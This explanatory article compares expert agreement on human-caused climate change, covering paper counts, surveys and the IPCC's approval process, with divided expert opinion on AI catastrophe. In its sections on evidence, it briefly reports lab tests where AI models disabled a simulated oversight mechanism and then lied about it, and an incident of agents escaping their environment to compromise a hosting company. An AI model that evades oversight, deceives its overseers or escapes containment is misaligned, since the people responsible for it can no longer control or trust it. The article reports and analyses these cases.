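# Expert Consensus and Dissent on Climate Change and on AI Risk

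## What expert agreement means, and which claims it covers

A scientific consensus is a judgment about a specific claim shared by a large majority of qualified experts. The best-known modern example is the agreement among nearly all climate scientists that human activity, chiefly burning fossil fuels, is warming the planet. A small minority disputes this. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have no such consensus on whether advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Leading figures in the field put the chance anywhere from almost zero to near certainty.

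Experts in both fields have issued warnings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, has published major reports since 1990. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and other AI pioneers backed him (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Few members of the public can check either warning, so they look to what other experts think. How does the pattern of opinion among climate scientists differ from that among AI researchers? And how much does the public's response to a warning depend on whether the experts behind it are nearly unanimous or openly divided?

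### Consensus, dissent and contrarians

GreenFacts' *Scientific Consensus*, a glossary entry for lay readers, defines scientific consensus as the position that most specialists in a field generally agree on at a given time. This definition allows for dissent and later revision, and the entry adds that a consensus is not certain to be true. It still recommends relying on the consensus when one lacks the expertise to judge.

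Skeptical Science, a website that answers objections to climate science, points out that knowledge of the climate rests on measurements rather than expert agreement, and that a statement about consensus only describes the state of understanding. Expert agreement is still informative to an outsider because specialists know the data and have strong professional reasons to find mistakes in one another's work. If most of them still reach the same answer, the data are probably the reason. This inference is weaker where data are limited, because experts can then agree out of shared habit, or disagree without anyone having made a mistake.

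Dissent is an expert's disagreement with the view that prevails among their peers. Contrarianism is the narrower case of publicly rejecting a claim that the large majority of relevant experts accept. Light et al. (2022) write of "anti-consensus" climate scientists, who are a small minority of the field. A person can be a contrarian about one claim and not about another. A climatologist who accepts that humans cause warming but expects less of it than most colleagues do is dissenting about the amount, which doesn't make them a contrarian about the cause. The term has little use for AI catastrophe, because there is no large majority on either side for a researcher to reject, whether they put the risk near zero or near certainty.

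### People, papers and official assessments

Surveys are the usual way to measure agreement among experts. Surveyors list qualified experts, ask each the same question and count the answers, so the result depends on who is on the list, who replies and how the question is worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) contacted people who had published in six leading venues the year before. Of these, 2,778 (15%) took part, giving probabilities for outcomes that included human extinction. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that they are not. Both results can be right, because someone may think extinction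 has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about something more likely or more immediate.

Researchers also measure agreement by counting published papers. They collect the papers on a topic, sort them by whether they accept a claim, reject it or take no position, and report the shares. Authors who publish more therefore have more influence on the result. The *Consensus Handbook* (2024), a guide to climate communication, covers paper counts, surveys of scientists and analyses of their public statements, all of which find high agreement. Paper counts work well for claims that researchers test in their papers, but poorly for claims about human extinction from AI, because nobody can test those directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the evidence on risks from future AI capabilities comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical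 analysis.

That report is an example of an official assessment, in which an appointed group reads the research and agrees on a common text. The IPCC is the model for climate. Over 100 independent experts helped write the AI report, and more than 30 countries and several international organisations nominated its advisory panel. Such an assessment need not reach a consensus on the substance. For example, the writers agreed that experts disagree about whether AI systems might escape human control, with some finding outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible and others not.

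In May 2023, many of the best-known people in AI signed a one-sentence open letter that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). The signatures show that some of the field's leading figures are concerned, but they can't be used to estimate what share of the field agrees, because nobody knows how many researchers read the letter and declined to sign.

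### AI catastrophe and how it might happen

Here, "AI catastrophe" means an outcome of AI as bad as mass death, human extinction or permanent human disempowerment. Definitions vary between surveys and papers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), for instance, counts a threat to humanity's existence, humanity's durable disempowerment, or a collapse of civilisation too severe to recover from as existential. Many of the arguments involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI able to do practically any intellectual task as well as a person. Definitions of AGI also vary, and Grace and colleagues avoided the term. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", a demanding standard that is met when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

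People fear two main routes to catastrophe. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm, for example by getting its help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In loss of control, AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term both for systems that actively undermine controls in pursuit of their own goals and for a passive version in which people hand over control. The active version usually starts from misalignment, a gap between what a system tends to do and what its developers intended. Many researchers also worry about recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) describes as AI systems taking over much of the work of designing and training their successors, perhaps faster than humans could do it alone.

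### Five levels of claim

Nobody agrees or disagrees with "climate change" or "AI risk" as a whole. Experts answer narrower questions, and these come in five kinds.

| Level of claim | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Is it happening? | Has the Earth warmed over the past century? | Do AI systems already get around the controls on them? |
| What causes it? | Is human activity the main cause of recent warming? | Do faulty goals in training produce such behaviour? |
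| How large will it be? | How much warming would a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually cause? | How much would AI speed up technical progress once it does most research? |
| How harmful will it be? | How much danger do the effects of warming pose? | Could loss of control end in human extinction? |
| What should be done? | How fast should countries cut emissions? | Should governments slow the development of the most advanced AI? |

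In climate science, the finding that human activity is the main cause of recent warming is called attribution, and the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is called climate sensitivity.

Climate scientists agree less on the claims further down the table. The Journalist's Resource summarises a 2011 paper from George Mason University that surveyed 489 scientists in the earth, atmospheric, ocean and related sciences, a wider group than climate specialists. Of the respondents, 97% agreed that temperatures had risen over the past century and 84% that human-induced greenhouse warming was under way, but only 56% saw at least an even chance of a further 2°C within 50 to 100 years. On a ten-point scale of danger, 41% chose the top three points, 44% the middle of the scale and 13% the bottom. The figures are old, and later surveys of climate specialists found more agreement about the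 cause. Still, nearly all the respondents in this survey accepted that warming had occurred, while they disagreed about how much more would come and how bad it would be.

For AI, there is some hard evidence for the claims in the upper rows of the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The report used evidence from before December 2025 and judged that the systems of that time could not bring about a loss of control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI paused parts of its development work. Investigators can examine an escape of that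 kind, but it does not settle whether a later one could end in catastrophe.

Researchers can also study the causes of misalignment. The safety report describes an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its training had looked successful, but it had learned the wrong goal. Misalignment can also arise when the goal a system is given only approximates what the developer wanted.

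Below that, the answers are forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked whether AI that does nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median answer was "about even chance". On what to do, 35% of their respondents in 2023 felt most optimistic about slower AI progress over the next five years, 38% about faster progress and 27% about the current speed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted, but the questions differ, so comparing the two results does not show by how much.

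The last level also involves values and politics, which expertise in computing or the atmosphere cannot settle. In July 2026 researchers at AI labs asked for government support for tools to pace automated AI development, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The Trump administration responds to calls for a pause by saying that China would not pause. Two people who agree on the chance of catastrophe could still disagree about whether to slow down, because one gives more weight to the risk of continuing development than to the risk of falling behind, and the other does not.

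### Median, mean and spread

When experts answer with probabilities, the reader needs a way to summarize their answers. Suppose five researchers estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, here 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here 81 divided by 5, or 16.2%. It is more than three times the median because one person said 60%. If that person had said 100%, the mean would rise to 24.2% and the median would stay at 5%. The spread is how far apart the answers are. Its simplest measure is the range, here 60 percentage points. The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the answers, is less sensitive to extremes.

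When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. A news story could accurately report either average, but the two would give readers quite different impressions of what "AI researchers think".

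If all five researchers had instead said 5%, the median would be the same, but they would agree completely. So we can't tell from the median alone whether a field is united.

### Why 97% and 5% do not compare

The statement that 97% of climate scientists agree humans cause warming gives the share of scientists who hold that view, but not how sure each of them is. Some may be almost certain and others merely persuaded. In the statement that the median AI researcher gives extinction a 5% chance, the percentage is the middle researcher's estimate of how likely extinction is. It does not mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction, or that the other 95% have ruled it out. At least half of those who answered gave 5% or more.

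The claims also differ in how well they can be checked. Attribution concerns the cause of a change already under way, and scientists can check it against temperature records, the composition of the air and the predictions of physics. Extinction through AI would be unprecedented, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a rate. Grace and colleagues call their respondents' forecasts "educated guesses". On self-improving AI, Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. Under those conditions, competent and honest experts could be expected to give widely differing estimates, which is a reason for less confidence in any single estimate, including a very low one.

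A fair comparison of the two fields uses claims of the same level and statistics of the same kind. It compares climate scientists' estimates of the chance of disastrous warming with AI researchers' estimates of the chance of disaster, provided both groups were given a similar definition and time limit. It compares the share of climate scientists who agree with a claim with the share of AI researchers who agree with a similar one. Measured by shares, AI researchers are less divided than their extinction forecasts suggest, at least on one question about what should be done. Grace and colleagues found that 70% of the researchers they surveyed wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had.

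## How agreement among climate scientists was measured

The 97% figure comes from at least three separate studies. In one survey, 75 of 77 climate specialists agreed that human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. In a comparison of signed public statements, 97% to 98% of the 200 most prolific climate researchers supported the IPCC's conclusions. In a review of research abstracts, 97.1% of those that took a position on the cause of warming attributed it to humans. The three studies used different methods and samples and have different weaknesses, so together they are stronger evidence than any one alone.

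### Rating papers

In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes sorted 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 by whether they accepted that human activity was changing the climate. Oreskes judged that 75% accepted it, openly or by implication. The other 25% dealt with research methods or ancient climates and took no position, and none of the 928 disagreed. Oreskes counted papers about the effects of climate change, or about ways to limit it, as accepting the human cause by implication. This is the weak point of the method, because a biologist who studies what warming does to fish may have no view on what causes the warming.

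The search words also affect a count like this. Oreskes's essay in *Science* gave the search words as "climate change", and *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005), the journal's erratum, corrected this to "global climate change", a narrower phrase that finds far fewer papers. Benny Peiser, a critic, searched the same database and reported that several abstracts rejected or doubted the human cause. According to Skeptical Science, those papers either endorsed the consensus or reviewed other people's work, and Peiser withdrew his criticism.

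John Cook, who founded the website Skeptical Science, led a much larger count in 2013. Volunteers from the site searched for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and had 11,944 abstracts after removing unsuitable ones. Two people rated each abstract without seeing the authors' names or the journal. The scale ran from 1, for an explicit statement that humans are the main cause of recent warming, to 7, for an explicit statement that humans cause less than half of it. Level 3, implicit endorsement, included an abstract that called storing carbon in soil important for limiting climate change. The two raters disagreed about the level of endorsement in 33% of cases at first and in 16% after comparing their reasons. A third person settled the remaining disagreements.

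In the final count, 3,896 abstracts (32.6%) endorsed human causation, 78 (0.7%) rejected it, 40 (0.3%) called the cause uncertain and 7,930 (66.4%) took no position. The famous percentage leaves the last group out:

3,896 ÷ (3,896 + 78 + 40) = 3,896 ÷ 4,014 = 97.1%

Cook's team also rated 894 abstracts from the years Oreskes covered, found with her search phrase. Under the stricter rules, only 28% endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming and 72% took no position, but again none rejected it. The share of papers counted as endorsing this view therefore depends heavily on how raters classify abstracts that take no position, but rejections are nearly absent either way.

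### Papers that take no position

Critics objected to leaving two thirds of the abstracts out of the calculation. The Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, notes that the share falls to 33% when they are included. The economist Richard Tol also included them in one analysis in a comment on Cook's study. David Legates, a climatologist, and co-authors counted only abstracts that explicitly stated that humans caused most of the warming since 1950, and got 0.3%.

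In *Consensus on consensus* (2016), Cook, Oreskes and colleagues replied to Tol that scientists stop restating a claim once they regard it as settled. Geologists writing about an earthquake rarely state that continents move, so Tol's rule would find no consensus on plate tectonics either. This is a good reason not to treat silence as dissent, but it doesn't show that the silent authors agree.

In 2013 Cook's team emailed 8,547 authors and invited them to rate their own papers, using the full text instead of the abstract. About 1,200 (14%) replied, and their usable ratings covered 2,142 papers. Volunteers had counted 791 endorsements of human-caused warming and 12 rejections in the abstracts of these papers, while the authors reported 1,342 endorsements and 39 rejections. The authors rated more than half of the papers with apparently neutral abstracts as endorsing human-caused warming.

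Authors rated 1,381 of their own papers as taking a position, and 97.2% of those papers endorsed human causation. The figure is 98.5% in the volunteers' ratings of the same papers, counting only endorsements and rejections, so the volunteers, who accepted the consensus themselves, had missed some dissent. This difference is small. The low response rate is a bigger worry, since authors who reply may not be typical.

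The self-ratings do not answer Legates's objection, because a paper could count as an endorsement without saying how much of the warming humans had caused. Abstracts rarely say this. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, applied Cook's scale to a random sample of newer papers and found that only 19 of 2,718 abstracts named humans as the main cause. Asking scientists directly is a better way to learn whether they think humans caused most of the warming.

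Lynas and colleagues started from 88,125 papers published between 2012 and November 2020. They drew 3,000 at random and excluded 282 that were not about climate science. Of the 2,718 that remained, 845 endorsed the view that humans are causing climate change, 1,869 took no position and four rejected it. They argue that consensus is better defined as the absence of rejection, because researchers who doubted this view would be unlikely to publish so many studies of the effects of climate change without raising their doubts. The results for both samples depend far more on the definition of consensus than on the two decades of research between them.

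| Way of counting | Abstracts, 1991–2011 | Abstracts, 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements as a share of all abstracts | 32.6% | 31.1% |
| Endorsements as a share of abstracts taking a position | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Share of all abstracts that do not reject the claim | 99.3% | 99.9% |

A random sample could easily miss rare sceptical papers, so Lynas and colleagues also searched for them directly. Software scored all 88,125 papers by words typical of sceptical ones, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and Lynas read the 1,000 abstracts with the highest scores. He found 28 sceptical papers, 16 of them in the top 100, which suggests that relatively few remained further down the list. The original search for papers had looked for "climate change" without requiring "global" in front of it. Most of the sceptical papers would not have turned up under Cook's search terms, so the 2013 count may have missed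 some too.

Lynas did all the rating alone, and the team did not ask the rated papers' authors to check the results. Their paper concludes that the count helps put the urgency and seriousness of ending emissions beyond scientific doubt. A count of abstracts about the cause of warming can't support that conclusion, because urgency and seriousness are questions of harm and policy.

### Asking scientists

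Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman of the University of Illinois at Chicago invited 10,257 Earth scientists to take a two-minute online survey, and 3,146 (31%) replied. They published the results in 2009. When asked whether human activity was "a significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures, 82% of respondents said yes. The 97% figure comes from a much smaller group, the respondents who named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change. Of these 79 specialists, 77 answered the question and 75 said yes. Even if the 77 were a random sample of such specialists, the margin of error would run from about 91% to 99%.

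The question is also easy to say yes to, because someone who thinks humans have caused a third of the warming could call that significant. In a 2013 survey of the American Meteorological Society, which Cook and colleagues (2016) describe, 78% of members who specialised in climate and published mainly on it said the warming of the past 150 years was mostly human in origin. Another 10% said human and natural causes were equal, and a follow-up question found a further 5% who accepted some human contribution. The survey reported the total, 93%, as the share convinced that humans had contributed. That is 15 percentage points more than the share who thought humans were the main cause.

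Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues asked more exact questions in a 2012 survey, reported in *Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming*. They asked what share of the warming since the mid-20th century came from human greenhouse gas emissions, and separately how strongly each of several factors had contributed. About 6,550 people received invitations and 1,868 replied. Roughly 85% of those who gave a definite answer said greenhouse gases were the dominant cause, as did about 90% of respondents with more than ten climate papers.

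PBL (2015), the Dutch environmental assessment agency that ran the survey, explains that the invitation list included about 200 people who had signed statements critical of mainstream climate science, so that the main criticisms would be heard. Signatories made up almost 5% of respondents, and about half of them had published on climate only outside peer-reviewed journals. In an FAQ for the article, Verheggen accepts that including them somewhat magnifies views opposed to the consensus.

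The level of agreement again depended on which respondents were counted. On the question about the exact share of warming, only 1,461 of the 1,868 respondents chose a definite answer. The rest said that they did not know, that the answer was unknown, or something else. Agreement was 84% among those who chose a definite answer and 66% among all respondents, the figure critics quoted. In a response on Skeptical Science, the survey team said that many respondents found it hard to choose between numerical ranges. On the easier question about which factor contributed most, agreement was still 83% with the undecided included. The two results suggest that many scientists were sure greenhouse gases were the largest cause but were unwilling to put a number on their contribution.

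Myers, Doran and colleagues repeated the 2009 survey ten years later in *Consensus revisited* (2021). They checked respondents' expertise independently instead of relying only on self-reports, and asked whether the Earth was getting warmer "mostly because of human activity". Of 153 confirmed climate experts, all but two (98.7%) said it was. Agreement was 100% among those who had published at least 20 papers on climate change between 2015 and 2019. This result is stronger than the original 97% because the group was twice as large and the claim more demanding, though the respondents were still volunteers.

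### Comparing signatories

*Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) used existing documents to classify researchers, instead of surveying them. It counted researchers as "convinced" if they had signed one of four statements supporting action on climate change or had helped write the physical-science volume of the IPCC's 2007 report, and as "unconvinced" if they had signed a sceptical statement or petition. The team ranked the resulting 1,372 researchers by how much each had published on climate. Of the top 200, 97% to 98% were in the convinced group.

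Across all 1,372 names the share was only 66%, but that number means little because it depends on how many people each side persuaded to sign something and which documents the researchers included.

The method assumes that IPCC authors agree with the IPCC report. Anderegg and colleagues defended this assumption by noting that 117 of the 619 contributors had signed a supportive statement and only one had signed a sceptical one. They added that the results were similar when they counted only people who had signed one of the four supportive statements. A signature can also go out of date. One of the 50 most-published researchers was classed as unconvinced because of a statement signed in 1992, and complained of being misclassified. Reclassifying that person would have left no unconvinced researchers in the top 50.

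The study by Anderegg and colleagues leaves out scientists who signed nothing and worked on no IPCC report. Physics World reported that Lorraine Whitmarsh, a social scientist at Cardiff University, welcomed the study but was somewhat concerned about how it selected people. Anderegg and colleagues conceded that their data could not cover scientists who had not declared a view, and pointed to surveys of scientists that had reached similar figures. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the study more useful as a check on the surveys than as a measurement of the whole field.

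### Agreement and expertise

Cook and colleagues collected results for broad groups of scientists and for the active climate researchers, or nearest equivalent, within those groups. The questions differ between the rows below, so results are best compared within a row.

| Wider group surveyed | Agreement in the wider group | Agreement among the more specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Earth scientists, 2009 | 82% of 3,146 | 97% of 77 |
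| Researchers on all aspects of climate change, 2012 | 84% of 1,461 | 89% of 623 |
| American Meteorological Society members, 2013 | 73% of 1,821 | 93% of 124 |
| Natural scientists at a group of US universities, 2014 | 92% of 698 | 97% of 306 |
| Members of a general US science association, 2015 | 87% of 3,748 | 93% of 132 |

In every case the specialists agree more than other scientists. In the 2009 survey, agreement was lowest among economic geologists (47%), who study deposits such as ores and fuels, and meteorologists (64%). Only 36 meteorologists answered, so the 64% figure is rough. In the 2019 repeat, 91% of meteorologists agreed, which suggests that the specialists' view had spread to a neighbouring field.

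Tol's comment reports agreement from 7% to 100% across these studies. The 7% comes from the unconvinced group in Verheggen's survey. Cook and colleagues object that this group was selected for its opinion, which settles the result in advance, and that it included non-experts. They conclude that 90% to 100% of publishing climate scientists agree, depending on the question, the date and the sample. Most of the evidence for that range comes from the co-authors' own studies, so it isn't an independent check, but surveys by other teams in the same collection mostly had similar results.

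It is harder to establish why agreement rises with expertise. The obvious reason is that specialists know the evidence best. Selection could also explain it, since people who already believe in human-caused warming may be more likely to enter the field, and its journals may be more willing to publish them. Anderegg and colleagues answer that they took their publication data from Google Scholar, which also indexes journals receptive to sceptical work, and that the unconvinced researchers differed in training as well as in output. Some critics said the study should have counted only specialists in detecting warming and identifying its cause. The team replied that almost nobody in the unconvinced group published such research, so this narrower definition of expertise would not help the sceptics.

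### How agreement formed

Agreement was much weaker a generation ago. In 1978 the US National Defense University asked 24 experts to forecast the climate to 2000. Most expected some warming, but the combined forecast gave a 35% chance of cooling. In 1991 Gallup asked 400 members of two American scientific societies, for meteorology and geophysics, whether human-induced greenhouse warming was already occurring, and 66% said yes. Among the 97 who were doing research on global warming, the figure was 67%, so specialists were about as likely to agree as their colleagues. If specialists agreed more in later surveys only because the field attracts people who already believe in human-induced warming, we would expect a gap in 1991 too. The Gallup result is therefore some evidence against that explanation, though 97 people is a small group.

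In the 2007 survey behind the George Mason paper, members of the same two societies answered the same question, and 84% said yes, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons over time. Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch, who surveyed climate scientists repeatedly, found a steeper rise, from 40% in 1996 to 53% in 2003 and 83.5% in 2008, but they changed their question and their sampling between surveys. Critics also alleged that the password for the 2003 web survey had reached a mailing list of people who reject climate science. In the 2008 survey, 36% of respondents took "climate change" to mean any change at any time, for any reason. Part of the apparent rise may therefore come from better surveys.

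In 2010, the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman published an analysis that used citations rather than opinions to measure agreement, covering 9,432 papers on climate and global warming from 1975 to 2008. Papers in a divided field mostly cite their own side, but when the dispute ends, citations cross the old boundary and the camps become harder to find. A statistic called modularity measures this division. It is the share of all citation links that fall within camps, minus the share expected if links formed at random.

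Suppose a field has two equal camps and 12 links. If six links fall inside each camp and none between them, each camp contains half of the links, compared with the quarter expected by chance, so modularity is (0.5 − 0.25) + (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. If three links fall inside each camp and six run between them, each camp contains the quarter expected by chance, and modularity is zero.

Shwed and Bearman found by this method that a consensus on human-caused warming was forming in the early 1990s, earlier than others had thought. Cook and colleagues compare its strength to that of the consensus that smoking causes cancer. Because the calculation ignores what the papers contain, raters cannot bias it, but it also cannot produce a percentage or identify which claim researchers had stopped disputing. The result seems to conflict slightly with the 1991 Gallup survey, in which a third of active researchers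 did not answer yes. The two are compatible if consensus was only beginning to form then, or if scientists had largely stopped disputing the greenhouse effect in print while many still doubted that the resulting warming had already begun.

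## How the IPCC reaches agreed findings, and what AI has instead

Surveys and paper counts measure what individual scientists think or publish. In climate policy, governments mostly cite IPCC text that scientists wrote and governments approved. In September 2013 the IPCC concluded that it is "extremely likely that human influence has been the dominant cause" of the warming since the mid-20th century. No official body has produced a comparable sentence about AI catastrophe, although two international groups of experts now assess the research on AI.

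### One finding, from authors to approval

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its authors are volunteers. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses each chapter's authors. For the 2013 report on physical science, Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from 39 countries, plus more than 600 contributing authors.

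The sentence about human influence is based on a chapter about detecting climate change and identifying its causes. The chapter compared observed temperatures with computer simulations. Simulations that included only natural influences, such as volcanoes and changes in the sun, did not reproduce the warming since 1951, but those that added human emissions did.

The authors then estimated each contribution to the warming between 1951 and 2010, which was about 0.6 to 0.7°C. Greenhouse gases had probably added 0.5 to 1.3°C. Other human influences, mainly particles that reflect sunlight, had an effect between 0.6°C of cooling and 0.1°C of warming. Natural influences and the climate's own variability each changed the temperature by at most 0.1°C in either direction. Even if both had added the full 0.1°C, they would explain only 0.2°C, less than half of the warming.

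An older edition of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* sets out three stages of review. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the summary. Reviewers sent 54,677 comments on drafts of the 2013 report, and the authors had to respond in writing. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who take no part in drafting. Guidance from the IPCC (2024) requires them to make sure that "genuine controversies are reflected adequately". Dissenting experts can therefore get their objections considered, but the authors do not have to accept them.

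IPCC authors rate how strong the evidence is and how well the studies agree, and combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where the evidence supports a probability, they can state it with a standard term. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. These figures express the authors' joint judgment of how probable the finding is, whereas the 97% from surveys is a share of scientists.

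Government delegates met in Stockholm from 23 to 26 September 2013 and went through the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line with the authors present. Delegates could ask for different wording, and the authors could refuse any change that their chapters did not support. The IPCC works by consensus, so one government can hold up a sentence for hours. If it still objects at the end, it can have its view recorded. Delegates accept the long chapters as a whole, without negotiating the text.

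*IPCC Process* explains that after the approval session, authors adjust the chapters to match changes in the summary. This step led to a dispute in 1996, when the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC of deception because the chapter on the causes of warming had changed after governments met in Madrid the year before. Benjamin Santer, the chapter's lead author, replied that he had made the changes in response to review comments and that the rules required them. The IPCC now publishes drafts and review comments, which helps because outsiders can't easily tell from the two versions alone whether an edit corrected the science or softened it.

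Governments can also fail to agree. In late 2025 they again failed to settle the timetable for the next set of reports (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Many wanted the main volumes finished in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted governments to have more time to read them.

### From "natural variability" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC has published a statement about the cause of recent warming in each of its six main assessments.

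| Year | Wording on the cause of warming | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming "could be largely due to this natural variability" | None |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None |
| 2001 | Most of the warming over the last 50 years is "likely to have been due to the ..." | 66–90% |
| 2007 | Most of the warming since the mid-20th century is "very likely due to the observed increase ..." | Over 90% |
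| 2013 | "It is extremely likely that human influence has been the dominant cause" | At least 95% |
| 2021 | "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | Stated as fact |

The 1990 report also correctly predicted that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more. The 1995 sentence on human influence came out of long negotiations in Madrid, where Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressed for weaker language and "appreciable" was changed to "discernible".

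The sentences in the table make different claims, so they do not show one claim growing steadily more certain. The 1995 report said only that human influence was detectable. The 2001 and 2007 reports attributed most of the warming to greenhouse gases, and the 2013 report attributed most of it to all human influences together. The 2021 sentence does not mention a share, so someone who thought humans had caused 40% of the warming could accept it and still reject the 2013 sentence.

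The 2021 summary treats it as certain that humans have warmed the planet, and estimates the amount separately. Its best estimate is that humans caused 1.07°C of warming between the late 19th century and the 2010s, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. Observed warming over the same period was 1.06°C.

The IPCC's official wording lagged behind the research. Shwed and Bearman analyzed citations and found that a consensus on human-caused warming was forming in the early 1990s, but the IPCC did not attribute most of the warming to greenhouse gases until 2001. Some delay is reasonable for a body that has to convince every government, but such a body may also leave findings out.

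### What a consensus text can miss

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future speeding up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because models could not yet simulate it. The report explained this and said that it could not give an upper limit. But many readers remember a number better than the warning attached to it, and the top of the range was lower than the 88 centimetres in the 2001 report.

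In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues used this case to argue that the search for agreement draws attention to the expected outcome and leaves the least understood processes, which may produce the worst outcomes, out of the headline figures. Governments had by then accepted that humans were warming the planet. In Oppenheimer's view, they next needed a full account of the uncertainty, including possibilities on which the IPCC's authors could not agree.

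Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the physical science report, and several of its authors replied that the report had stated these uncertainties openly. They were right, and inventing an upper limit without published research to support it would have been worse than omitting one. But Oppenheimer's complaint still applies to how the result was presented, because a range that excludes a major process looks like a complete forecast. The IPCC later changed its practice. In 2021 it gave a likely range reaching about one metre by 2100 under very high emissions, and added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. A consensus report can therefore include an extreme outcome if its authors may describe it without agreeing on its probability.

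In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Oppenheimer argued more broadly that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They reasoned that scientists value restraint and scepticism, and lose more credibility when a dramatic forecast fails than when a mild one proves too low. Attacks from contrarians may make them more cautious still. Their examples included sea level, which had risen near the top of the range that the IPCC projected in 2001, and Arctic sea ice, which had shrunk faster than most models had simulated.

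The team did not choose its examples at random, so they show that underestimates happen but not how often. Surface temperatures had risen roughly as projected. The IPCC has also erred in the alarming direction, wrongly stating in its 2007 volume on impacts that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Problems with the 2007 assessment led the IPCC to ask the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review its procedures in 2010. Hicks and Ward describe several reforms that followed. The glacier mistake was a failure of checking. Review by like-minded experts is less likely to catch the habit of mind that Brysse and colleagues describe.

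### The International AI Safety Report

AI has no equivalent of the IPCC's approved summary. The closest thing to an IPCC report is an assessment of advanced AI that began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to lead it. The government also agreed to provide the secretariat until the report has a permanent host (UK government, 2025).

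The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* summarises the rules for this work: the report should explain where experts disagree and why, and its contributors should try to reach consensus but can note dissenting views where differences remain. In the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the 96 contributing experts wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

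*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the 2025 edition as finding "broad consensus" that the AI of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The same passage reports that experts disagreed about whether it would happen within the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it severe enough to deserve attention.

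The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026. It repeated the judgment about existing systems and again could not offer a shared forecast: "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly". The report traced the dispute to disagreements over how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. Sceptics argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report also found too little evidence to determine whether the abilities and tendencies of current systems would develop into a danger of losing control.

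No government approves the text of the International AI Safety Report. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to change. The 2025 panel included an official from the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition. The reviewers include AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which can correct errors about their own systems but also have an interest in how the report describes the risks. The writers' control over the text limits the companies' influence, but it does not give the writers access to evidence that the companies keep private.

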